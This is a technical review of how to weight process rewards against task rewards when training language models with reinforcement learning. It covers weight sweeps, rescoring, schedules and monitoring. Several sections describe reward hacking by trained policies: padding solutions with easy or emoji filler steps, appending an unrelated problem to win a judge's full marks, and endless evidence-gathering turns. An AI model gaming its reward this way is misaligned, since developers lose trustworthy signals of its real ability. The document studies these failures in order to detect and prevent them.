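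Adding a 10% share of task reward was associated with valid traces on 27 of 45 questions (0.60) rather than 10 (0.22), and with accuracy less than three points lower. The gap in valid traces is too wide to attribute to the choice of questions. But the untrained model already produced 25 valid traces, so the mixture seems to have preserved the validity of the reasoning, which training on either reward alone reduced.

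The process-only model had the lowest share of matching steps, although its reward was supposed to raise that share. The formula divides correct steps by "total steps" but does not specify whether these are the model's own steps or those of the worked solution. If they are the worked solution's steps, extra steps do not lower the reward until the length penalty begins, which would explain both the long traces and the low share. The 45 questions are also harder on average than the full test set.

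Accuracy oddly fell by 4.45 points when the process reward was added at a weight of 0.1, then rose with every further increase in the weight. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict, but a conflict ought to show at 0.5 as well. Outscoring cannot be the cause either, since λ is only 0.11. GRPO's division lets the process reward determine the advantages in all-fail groups even at this small weight, but the effect is the same at 0.5 and 0.9, where accuracy improved. The simplest explanation may be an unlucky run, since Palandye and colleagues trained each setting only once and describe the differences as indicative and not statistically confirmed.

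Even with repeated runs, the sweep could not separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the credit for correct steps, because both are part of the process reward and raising w strengthens both. The reference check also misjudges valid solutions that take another route, but a wrong attempt can hardly gain a higher score from it by sounding thorough, as it can from an LLM judge. When Tan and colleagues trained a larger model on a judge's rubric score alone, the model's accuracy collapsed. The success of w = 1 on GSM8K therefore does not justify giving a learned judge the same weight.

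### Sweeps on larger models

Research on larger models has not settled on a value for the weight. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tool use, with GPT-5-mini scoring each subgoal from 0 to 3 against a checklist for the skill involved. Its standard weights were 0.3 for the process reward and 0.7 for the final answer, which corresponds to a λ of 0.43 if the judge's scores were rescaled to between 0 and 1 before the rewards were combined. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 43.3% to 63.3%, but that result alone does not show whether another weight would have done better.

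*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) compares weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B with a trained PRM. Results on three sets of mathematics problems improved with each increase. Because the highest weight tested was the best, the sweep does not show where the gains would end.

A small weight on the process reward can be enough. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) studies logical reasoning with a process reward for matching a reference trace, given only when the final answer is correct. Without this reward, reinforcement learning lowered performance on abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts. Giving the process reward a share of 0.2 corrected this, although the main experiments used 0.8. A high share is less risky in this design because an attempt with a wrong final answer earns no process reward.

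*CanvasAgent* (2026) compares training with both rewards to training with each one alone, for an agent that creates and edits images with software tools. With both rewards, the agent scored 0.849 for its conduct and its images scored 0.869 for alignment. With only the process reward, the conduct score was higher, at 0.907, but the alignment score was 0.320. Alignment was also low, at 0.421, when the agent was trained with only the task reward. The process reward evidently helped the agent produce better images, and the task reward kept it from pursuing good conduct without producing good images.

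Increasing a reward's weight does not always improve the quality it measures. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models that turn written descriptions into business process models, with separate scores for syntax, meaning and practical usefulness. Raising the syntax share of the weight from a third to 60% lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, because the policy had settled on a narrow set of similar, faulty outputs. The experiment weights three kinds of output quality rather than a task reward against a process reward, but the same could happen to a policy that trains too hard on a process score.

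Deng and colleagues ran a more careful sweep of λ, with five random seeds per setting, on policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images and instructions. For each λ, they measured how many fewer rollouts training needed to match the best result of GRPO with a success reward alone. Successes that involved collisions counted for less.

| λ | Rollouts saved, lifting a pot | Rollouts saved, moving a can |
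|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% |
| 1 | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 53% | never matched |

Below the outscoring limit, the choice of λ made little difference. At λ = 1 and above, the results were erratic, although λ = 2 did well on one task. When random scores replaced the execution score, performance never matched the baseline on the pot task, and matched it on the can task only at λ = 0.2 and 0.5. This indicates that the execution score's benefit did not come only from breaking ties. Much of it still came from groups in which every rollout had the same outcome, which the baseline discards. With 32 rollouts per group instead of eight, such groups were rarer and the advantage over the baseline almost disappeared.

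None of these sweeps varied the weight of an LLM judge. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, a λ between about 0.2 and 0.5 is a cautious starting point for a judge of unknown reliability, because it is well below the outscoring limit. The evidence for higher weights comes from measures that are hard to satisfy with a wrong attempt, and from one trained PRM.

### Rescoring logged rollouts

A sweep requires at least one training run per weight. A developer can rule out some weights before training by sampling several attempts at each task from the starting policy, storing the task and process rewards separately, and recomputing the totals for different values of λ.

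One test of a fixed weight uses the outscoring condition. When a wrong attempt has a higher process score than a correct attempt at the same task, the correct attempt keeps the higher total reward only if λ is below (T_c − T_w)/(P_w − P_c). In the four-rollout example, the correct answer had a process score of 0.2 and the failures had 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives limits of 5, 2.5 and 1.67. A λ of 2 would therefore reverse the ranking of one of the three pairs, and a λ of 3 would reverse two. With a few hundred tasks, the developer can see what share of pairs a given weight would reverse.

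A second test compares the total reward with held-out quality, which is measured by something outside the reward, such as hidden tests or human grades. The task reward can't be used as this measure because the total always agrees with it best when λ is zero, so the test would always lead to dropping the process reward.

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, ran this second test on 3,360 logged trajectories of language-model agents that build predictive models from tables of data. Their reward gives a weight of 0.55 to performance on validation data, 0.15 to planning, and 0.30 to checks on the code and working method. They recalculated it under 15 sets of weights. For each of ten tasks, they then measured the rank correlation between the reward during the work and the final performance on a hidden test set. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the attempts in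 the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

Under the original weights, the average correlation was 0.176, and the correlation was positive on nine of the ten tasks. The average was highest, at 0.239, when validation performance was the only component. It was 0.091 with only planning and code checks, and 0.050 with code checks alone, where the confidence interval included zero. In this setting, good conduct, as the checks measured it, was only weakly correlated with a good result. Tsymbalov and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task because pooling the tasks gave a misleading figure. Differences in difficulty between tasks can create or hide a correlation regardless of the quality of the work.

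Rescoring cannot show how an agent's behaviour will change in response to the reward, because it holds that behaviour fixed. In the same study, two prompts told the agents to maximise the reward. Average reward rose by 0.003 under one prompt and 0.014 under the other, while hidden-test quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039 from 0.754. The positive correlation in the logged trajectories did not predict this fall in quality. A developer can therefore use rescoring to reject a weight, but a weight that passes may still fail once the policy trains against it.

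Repeating the check on later checkpoints reduces the risk. Deng and colleagues examined their process score in trained policies, using 56 rollouts in each of 256 scenes per task. On every task, successes had a higher average execution score than failures in at least 89.5% of the scenes that contained both. Comparing attempts within a scene holds difficulty constant. The strong agreement between process score and success helps explain why their results depended so little on λ.

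### The case for a fixed weight

A fixed weight leaves one number to tune, and a coarse search may be enough if performance varies as little with the weight below the limit as it did on the robot tasks. But even a coarse search can take a lot of computing time. One of Deng and colleagues' runs takes 12 to 16 hours on eight H100 processors, so testing five weights with five seeds each on a single task would take 300 to 400 hours on the same hardware.

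A fixed weight also keeps the objective the same throughout the run. An attempt that earns 1.1 at step 100 would earn 1.1 at step 1,000, so a rising reward curve reflects a change in the policy. If λ changes during the run, part of the rise may come from the new weighting. A fixed weight also helps PPO's value network, because the definition of the rewards it predicts does not change. Another team can reproduce the objective from λ, the two reward functions and the normalisation, without having to copy the timing of a schedule or the measurements behind an adaptive rule.

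The main objection to a fixed weight is that the best weight may differ between early and late training. Under GRPO, the effect of a constant λ changes anyway as successes become more common. Deng and colleagues tried reducing λ during training from starting values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and found no consistent improvement. However, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on chess, the error in its win-rate estimates levelled off under fixed weights but kept falling under adaptive ones.

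A fair test of an adaptive method compares it with the best fixed weight from a sweep. If the method beats a fixed λ of 1 but keeps λ near 0.3 for most of the run, a fixed λ of 0.3 might have done just as well.

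## How a model over-optimises the process reward, and how to detect it

Rescoring logged rollouts can rule out a bad process weight, but during training the policy may learn ways to raise its process score that don't appear in those rollouts. Some exploits are predictable from the score's formula. For example, if the score is an average over steps, the policy can raise it by adding easy steps. Other exploits depend on a weakness in the judge and only become visible during the run.

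### Padding an average with easy steps

Many process rewards are the share of steps that a judge marks as correct. With e errors in n steps, the score is 1 − e/n, so one error lowers the score less in a longer solution. One error in 10 steps gives 0.90, and one error in 20 gives 0.95. The policy can raise its score by removing the error or by adding correct steps. Adding steps is usually easier, because a step that just restates the question is hard to get wrong.

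Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this with a PRM that they had trained without answer keys. The PRM judges each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was

R = 0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y

where k is the number of steps marked correct and y is the verdict, 1 or 0. Because y also comes from the PRM, the run had no independent task reward.

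The reward and the average number of steps rose together throughout the run. On one competition problem, the policy wrote a 19-step solution after 80 updates and a 39-step solution after 270. Both reach the correct answer, but the longer one uses steps 2 to 10 to do what the shorter one does in two steps. Of the four ways of using the PRM that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest test accuracy, although its training reward was the only one that climbed steadily.

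Padding can affect training even though it adds little to the reward. With one error and a weight of 0.4, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the reward by only 0.02. But when all 16 rollouts in a group get the same verdict, GRPO cancels that weight, just as it cancels λ in an all-fail group. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from the formula.

A different formula produced the opposite behaviour. In a solution with n steps, each correct step earned 1/n and each wrong step lost 1/n, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. The method then normalised these values across all the steps in the group. The policy learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers. The PRM still judged the parts separately, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive advantage.

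Longer solutions can also make the PRM less reliable. In another variant, a successful solution earned credit only for its correct steps, and a failed one lost credit only for its incorrect steps. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing and the PRM marked few steps as wrong. As a result, nearly every step of a successful solution earned credit, and hardly any step of a failed one lost any.

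### Collecting reward for needless steps

A sum of step scores has no upper limit, whereas their average can't exceed 1. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that a policy can exploit this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, giving 5 for a correct answer and adding the PRM's score for every step. That corresponds to a λ of 0.2, which would be cautious for an averaged score. With a summed score, it guarantees that correct attempts earn more than incorrect ones only if solutions have fewer than five steps.

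Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy began with vague steps such as "Establish formula", which the PRM scored above 0.9. It then added many steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The ones shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the total still reached 146.42, so the 5 points for a correct answer made little difference. Giving filler low scores does not prevent this exploit as long as every step earns a positive score. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 11.2% after one epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% with the task reward alone.

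Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clipping, replaces a step's score p with min(p − η, 0), where η is a threshold. If η were 0.9, a step scored 0.98 would get a reward of 0 and one scored 0.20 would get −0.70. Extra steps can never raise the total, because no step's reward is above 0. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The total is 0.9, which is the first step's score, and it stays the same however many steps follow.

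Clipping and Delta both prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with the two combined, less than one point above the task reward alone. The combination also beat the task reward on almost every measure for six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Normalising the PRM's scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two epochs and 12.4% after five.

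Later experiments show that limiting the total process reward does not always prevent over-optimisation. The policy in *ScalePRM* padded its solutions even though its reward was an average. Wang's prediction reward also had a capped total, but it led to collapse under GRPO. This did not happen under PPO, the method that Gao, Xu and colleagues used. Their remedies remove the reward for endless output, but developers using GRPO also have to choose the normalisation carefully.

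### Getting the judge to score a different problem

A judge can also give full marks to an attempt that fails the task completely. In some runs, Rahman and colleagues used only the PRM's score as the reward and set no rules for the answer's format. The training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the PRM gave 1.0 to a response that answered a question about walking speed incorrectly and then multiplied a small matrix by −½.

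With a reward model that gave only a verdict, without judging the individual steps, training seemed stable for much longer. The reward rose smoothly until about training step 400, when that run collapsed too.

The fix was a few lines of code that gave an attempt no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this fix, the PRM that explained its judgements raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key. A weak judge can therefore be useful once the developer has blocked its worst exploit, but such rules only cover exploits that someone has already seen. Giving the judge a reference solution doesn't guarantee that exploits will be prevented either, since Tan and colleagues' rubric-only run ended with the model similarly switching to a different problem.

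A real task reward would pay nothing for the appended problem. The process reward might still pay for it, and in an all-fail group under ordinary GRPO that would be enough to reinforce it. (Paying the process reward only for correct answers, which a later section covers, closes this route.)

### Filler text and collapses without recovery

Some runs fail early and never recover. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 3 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. The reward combined answer accuracy with several other scores, including one for how closely the reasoning matched a reference and one for a response length of 150 to 400 tokens. A response within that range earned 1, the same as a correct answer.

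The length reward gave small models that did not reliably write out their reasoning a strong incentive to write more. Some padded their answers with line breaks or repeated the same step. Sinha and colleagues report that this could cause a sudden collapse early in training from which the policy never recovered. They trace the collapse to the length reward, so it is not evidence against the score for matching the reference reasoning. The amplification of tiny differences can't explain it either, because their version of GRPO never divides by less than 1.

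Their remedy was to give half the length reward from 100 tokens and the full reward from 150, but none if a response contained more than five line breaks in a row. This gave the models a smaller first target and stopped rewarding the crudest filler. They report no accuracy figures for the collapsed runs and do not say how many there were. Their follow-up, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), repeats the account almost word for word, so the two papers count as one observation.

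An experiment in *ScalePRM* suggests why a collapsed policy may be unable to recover. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each of 16 solutions for agreeing with the most common answer, in place of an answer key. For about 150 steps the policy did as well as one trained with real answers. It then learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 solutions agree, every advantage is zero, and GRPO can't move the policy away from the wrong answer.

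### Why the total reward hides the problem

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the success rate falls from 50% to 42% while the average process score rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The average total reward rises from 0.70 to 0.77, so a developer who plots only the total sees steady progress. The total rises whenever λ times the gain in the process score exceeds the loss in the task reward. At this λ, a gain of 0.3 in the process score offsets a loss of up to 15 percentage points in the success rate.

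Averaging over all tasks can hide over-optimisation. If the policy improves on easy tasks while learning to exploit the process reward on hard ones, the average task and process rewards may both rise. Plotting both rewards by task difficulty, along with the share of groups in which every attempt fails, can help reveal the problem.

Tracking the advantages can't replace tracking the task and process rewards separately. GRPO centres the advantages on zero in every group, so their average looks the same whether or not the model is over-optimising the process reward.

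### A monitoring procedure

A developer can find some exploits before training. Gao, Xu and colleagues made correct solutions worse by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step in the middle or repeating the last sentence. They compared the rewards of the original and altered versions. The plain sum of PRM scores strongly favoured the solutions with added or repeated steps. Two common safeguards, a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length, could still favour some kinds of repetition. The later failures suggest also testing solutions with each step split in two, all the steps merged into one, or a different problem and its solution appended. If an altered version earns more than the original, the developer should fix the reward before training.

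No single measurement taken during training detects all the failures described above. None of these studies tested a rule for stopping a run, so the thresholds in the table are starting points.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | When to pause the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and process rewards, logged separately | A process score that rises at the expense of the task | Errors of a judge that supplies both rewards | The task reward falls over several checks while the process reward rises |
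| Length and number of steps | Padding, filler, and collapse into one step | Exploits that leave length unchanged | Either changes by half without a gain on held-out tasks |
| Share of attempts that hit the token limit | Runaway length | Padding that stays below the limit | The share doubles and exceeds about 10% |
| Variety of wrong answers to the same problem | Convergence on one answer | Padding in varied words | Variety falls while accuracy does not rise |
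| A second judge that gives no reward | Exploits specific to the first judge | Biases that both judges share | The first judge's scores rise while the second's fall |
| Held-out tasks with checkable answers | Loss of ability, whatever the cause | Poor reasoning behind correct answers | Accuracy falls by more than sampling noise at two successive checkpoints |

In a healthy run, the task reward and the process reward tend to rise and level off together. In the runs that Sinha and colleagues plotted, the format reward reached its maximum early, while accuracy and similarity to the reference reasoning improved and then levelled off at around the same time. If the process reward keeps climbing long after the task reward has levelled off, the developer should read some rollouts even if accuracy has not fallen. The policy may be improving its reasoning on problems it already solves, or it may just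 be padding that reasoning.

Length needs similar care, because a policy that learns to check its work will also write more. Measuring the length of correct and wrong attempts separately, on the same problems each time, makes the cause of an increase easier to identify. Average length can level off simply because many attempts reach the token limit. These attempts usually contain no final answer, so the task reward falls too, and a developer may mistake a length problem for a reasoning problem.

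Variety should be measured among wrong answers because correct answers to a mathematics problem are naturally alike. For an agent, the equivalent measure is the range of actions it takes or places it visits in an episode, which was very narrow in Wang's collapsed model.

The second judge should come from a different model family, see the original task, and first check whether the attempt addresses it. That check would have exposed the appended matrix problem. A second judge can still overrate reasoning because it is well laid out. In their 2026 follow-up, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how clearly each reasoning step referred to a specific part of the chart. The average rating rose from 2.18 out of 5 for the untrained model to 4.28 after training. On four of five datasets, however, a program that compared the models' reconstructed data tables with reference tables found more errors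 after training. Another automatic check found that the share of numbers in the reasoning that did not match the chart fell on all five. The higher rating therefore reflected a real improvement, but it did not reveal the worse tables. The developer should also directly check any claims in the reasoning that a program can verify.

The second judge also loses its independence if the developer uses its scores to choose among many checkpoints, because this favours checkpoints with whatever qualities the judge overrates. Rewarding visible reasoning can also make that reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) to automated graders during training.

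Held-out accuracy is the most direct test, but only if the problem set is large enough. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 500 problems is about 2.2 percentage points. If each checkpoint were tested on a new set of that size, accuracy would have to fall by more than about six points for the drop to be clearly more than noise. Using the same problems each time usually reduces this margin. AIME has only 30 problems, which gives a standard error of about nine points, so it is a poor basis for stopping a run.

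A check every 20 steps or so is reasonable at the start, since the fastest failure in *ScalePRM* was complete within 50 to 100 steps. Later checks can be further apart, but they should continue to the end of training, because one run collapsed only after 400 smooth steps and another between its second and fifth epochs.

When a signal crosses its threshold, the developer should pause the run and read a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts, where an exploit is most likely to be visible. If the developer confirms an exploit, the policy is unlikely to correct itself, so the developer should change the reward and resume training from the last checkpoint before the exploit appeared. With the old reward, the policy would probably learn the same exploit again.

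## Changing the weight on a preset schedule

The usual argument for changing the process weight during training is that a process reward helps most at the start and does most harm later. At the start, the policy rarely succeeds, so the task reward gives it little to learn from. Later, the policy has had time to learn what the judge overrates. A scheduled weight therefore usually starts high and falls to zero partway through the run. In a direct test on video editing, a falling weight beat both a fixed weight and the task reward alone. However, the researchers trained each version only once and picked the schedule after seeing the fixed weight fail. In Wang's household tasks, a slow decay to zero did not prevent the collapse.

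### The shape of a schedule

A decay needs a starting weight λ₀, a start s, a length L and a shape. If u is the number of the training update (one change to the model's parameters), the weight is

λ(u) = λ₀ up to update s

λ(u) = λ₀ · [1 − (u − s)/L]^p between updates s and s + L

λ(u) = 0 from update s + L onward

The decline is linear with p = 1 and cubic with p = 3. A cosine decay replaces the middle line with (λ₀/2) · [1 + cos(π(u − s)/L)]. The table shows all three schedules for a weight that falls from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30.

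| Update | Linear | Cosine | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.3645 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.256 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cubic curve loses almost half its weight in two updates. Between updates 21 and 29, its total process weight equals that of two updates at 0.5, while the linear and cosine curves each equal four and a half such updates. Two experiments that are both reported as "a decay over ten updates" may therefore have used quite different amounts of process reward.

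A ramp-up raises the weight instead, which suits a penalty that would stop an untrained policy from exploring. In an early example from robot control, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacles. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so the penalty for falling dominated early training and could teach the robot to stand still. They raised the weight of that penalty from 0.01 to 1, using w(t) = tanh(β(t − τ)) after a warm-up of τ steps. Over ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress early in training. With the published constants, β = 0.0004 and τ = 100, the weight would reach 0.95 within about 4,700 steps, but the paper puts the rise at about a million, so the units are worth checking before reusing the formula.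 Their method also learns a separate value estimate for each reward, so changing a weight does not disturb its predictions as it would with PPO's single value network.

A swap moves all the weight from one reward to the other, usually with R = wP + (1 − w)T, where w falls steadily from 1 to 0. This is equivalent to λ = w/(1 − w), so λ falls very unevenly. It is 3 a quarter of the way through the swap, 1 halfway through and 0.33 three quarters of the way through. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, a wrong attempt can outscore a correct one throughout the first half of the swap.

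Some methods change the weights in stages. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to call software tools, with separate rewards for the call's format, the tool name, the parameter names and the parameter values. The first stage multiplies the format reward by 2.5 and halves the others. The second emphasises tool and parameter names, and the third emphasises parameter values, which are the hardest to get right. The weights for each stage are preset, but recent rewards determine when each stage begins. The full method also samples the training examples differently, so its 3.29% improvement on a function-calling benchmark does not measure the effect of the stages alone.

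### Fixed and decaying weights in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They built 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 validation tasks from six others. In Content Selection the agent chooses clips, in Narrative Sequencing it puts them in order, and in Rough Cut it decides where each clip starts and ends. In Fine Cut it adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the video. The untrained model takes 15 to 22 turns on each of the first three and 87 on Fine Cut, with a limit of 100. (A turn is one request to the model, which may include several tool calls.)

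The task reward runs from 0 to 1. A program scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing against the released trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies 60% of the Rough Cut score and all of the Fine Cut score. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplies the process reward by judging each turn three times, and the three scores are averaged. Each judgement is +1 for new evidence, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine file operations, and −1 for demonstrated errors.

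Zhao and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per task and gave turn t of rollout i the advantage

A_{i,t} = A_task,i + λ · A_process,i,t

The task part is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole rollout. The process part compares turn t's score with the same turn's scores in the other rollouts and divides the difference by their standard deviation. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another used the cubic decay in the table above, so its last 20 updates used only the task reward.

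| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Rollouts cut off by a limit | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% | 41.7 |
| Task reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% | 45.1 |
| Fixed λ | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% | 82.4 |
| Decayed λ | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 56.9 |
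| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 1.5% | 41.1 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.0% | 11.8 |

(The fixed-weight figure for Narrative Sequencing follows from the overall score and the other three.)

With a fixed weight, the agent did worse than with the task reward alone on everything except Fine Cut. It made 166 tool calls per rollout instead of 52 and often ran out of turns or context while still gathering evidence, and an attempt that delivers nothing earns a task reward of zero. On Content Selection, the agent scored 0.482, hardly better than the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every clip. After update 30 of training, the task reward fell while the process reward kept rising.

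The scoring rules may explain the endless checking. Training compares turns at the same position, so a rollout that inspects another clip at turn 30 may outscore one that writes its answer to a file. The judge penalises repetition only when the agent runs the same command and gets the same text for three consecutive turns, so slightly varied checks are not penalised. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern across tasks. Rough Cut went from 38 turns under the task reward alone to 85 under the fixed weight, and Narrative Sequencing went from 32 to 85. Fine Cut, where long attempts are normal, rose only from 65 to 85.

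The run with the decaying weight kept many of the habits the process reward encouraged, even after 20 updates without it. The agent looked at 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 under the task reward alone, and its reasoning was longer than in either of the other two GRPO runs. Phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "let me recheck", appeared in 36% of its turns, up from 19%. This count does not measure whether the agent corrected anything, and longer reasoning gives such phrases more chances to appear. The limits still cut off 6.2% of rollouts, so the decay did not completely remove the side effects.

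The 26 Fine Cut tasks account for about 0.030 of the 0.034 gain in overall score over the task reward alone. The other 55 tasks gained less than 0.01 on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefits because its rollouts mix good and bad turns more than the others do, and the task reward alone gives every turn the same credit. This is plausible, but Fine Cut scores depend most on a judge model. The model that graded the final videos also supplied the task reward during training, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. The run without a process reward was trained against the same judge, which makes the comparison fairer but does not rule this out.

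The study has one training run per arm, all with the same seed. Each validation score averages four attempts at every task, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model but does not show how much a second training run would differ. The decaying run also branched from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. This is a sensible way to test the decay, because the two runs share their history up to that point, but it means there was only one early phase, which may have been a lucky one. Zhao and colleagues chose the decay window after seeing the fixed run's curves, so the result shows what a well-timed decay can do, and a developer who has to choose the window in advance may do worse.

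The two self-distillation runs used neither reward. They trained the model to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given either the reference answer or a suggestion for the next action. With reference answers, the model hardly changed. With suggestions, it learned to write very little and stop early, and it completed no Fine Cut task to any standard. These runs sampled one rollout per task instead of eight, so they are not directly comparable with GRPO, but they do show that more detailed feedback is not always better.

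### Swapping rewards on school mathematics

A smaller study tried a schedule in both directions. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K for 200 steps with four rollouts per problem. The "hard" reward gave 1 for the exact answer, plus a small bonus for the right format, capped at 1. The "continuous" reward was a weighted sum of four scores:

- how close the final number was to the correct one
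- how probable the model found its own text
- the length of the reasoning and its number of step words and mathematical symbols
- whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed

Only the closeness score uses the correct answer, and it gives near misses a high score. It combines e^(−ε), where ε is the relative error, with two measures of whether the answer has the right order of magnitude. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 90 gets at least 90% of the maximum score, whatever the weights of the three parts. In a word problem, that answer may come from a completely wrong method. The other three scores reward confident, long and consistent text, which a model can produce without solving the problem. Sahoo found that the model quickly improved on the easier scores, such as the probability of its own text, while correctness hardly changed.

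One hybrid run started with the continuous reward and moved linearly to the hard task reward between steps 50 and 150. Another moved in the opposite direction. The direction made no visible difference to accuracy, which was 33% in both runs. Accuracy was 40% with the hard task reward throughout and 28% with the continuous reward throughout.

The test used 100 problems and one seed. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the seven-point gap between the hard reward and the hybrids could be noise. According to the paper's abstract, hybrid rewards improved convergence speed and stability, but the paper's own figures give little support for this. The hybrids and the continuous reward alone reached their best accuracy at step 4, and the hard reward did so at step 5. On the stability measure, 1/(1 + the variance of the reward), the hybrids scored 0.755 and 0.904,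 the hard reward 0.862 and the continuous reward 0.911. This measure is also hard to interpret for a hybrid, because the schedule itself changes the reward during the run.

The video-editing and GSM8K results are compatible because the process rewards measured different things. The video judge assessed whether a turn had made progress, and its feedback seems to have taught the agent useful habits at first. The continuous reward on GSM8K mostly measured surface features of the text. A schedule can limit how long a poor process reward affects the policy, but it cannot make that reward informative.

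### Why decay helped in one study and failed in another

Wang reduced λ from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve, but the policy still collapsed. Success began to fall at about step 57, when λ was still 0.068, and did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when λ was close to zero. The order of operations in the formulas may partly explain why the video-editing decay worked better. Zhao and colleagues normalised the process score before multiplying it by λ, whereas Wang added the weighted process reward to the task reward and then normalised the sum, which cancels λ in groups where every attempt fails.

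The table shows how much this matters as the weight decays, using the four failed rollouts from the earlier example, which have process scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It follows the cubic schedule and assumes an ε of one millionth, the value in Wang's code.

| Update | λ | Advantages if λ is inside the normalisation | Advantages if λ is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | ±1.16, ±0.39 | ±0.58, ±0.19 |
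| 25 | 0.0625 | ±1.16, ±0.39 | ±0.07, ±0.02 |
| 29 | 0.0005 | ±1.15, ±0.38 | ±0.0006, ±0.0002 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ outside the normalisation, the pressure from the process reward fades as planned. With λ inside, the pressure in an all-fail group stays at almost full strength until update 29 and then disappears at update 30, instead of decaying gradually. Wang describes the last 30 steps of the cosine run as effectively ordinary GRPO, but λ was still about 0.0095 when those steps began, almost the same as the 0.01 that led to collapse in another run. The process scores could still have dominated the advantages in any all-fail group where they varied.

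This explanation is an inference from the formulas, since neither study tested the same decay with both kinds of normalisation. Other differences between the studies could also matter. Video editing gives partial credit, so groups in which every rollout earns the same task reward should be less common. Zhao and colleagues also filtered out groups with zero variance. If they filtered on task-reward variance, they would have removed all-fail groups.

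Timing may matter as much as the formula. In another of Wang's runs, λ reached zero early, while success was still rising. That run did not collapse, even with λ inside the normalisation, and ended at 40.1% success, compared with 49.5% for GRPO without the prediction reward. A weight of exactly zero removes the process reward under either formula, but this helps only if the policy still succeeds often enough to learn from the task reward. Nothing Wang tried restored a collapsed policy. For example, removing the division by the standard deviation 70 steps after a collapse left success at zero at all 11 later checkpoints. The video-editing decay also began early, ten updates before the task reward started to fall in the fixed-weight run.

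Both studies therefore indicate that a decay must finish before serious damage occurs, but adding an early process reward improved results only in video editing. In the household tasks, even the well-timed decay ended more than nine points below the run without a process reward, although both figures come from single runs.

### Setting the start, length and end

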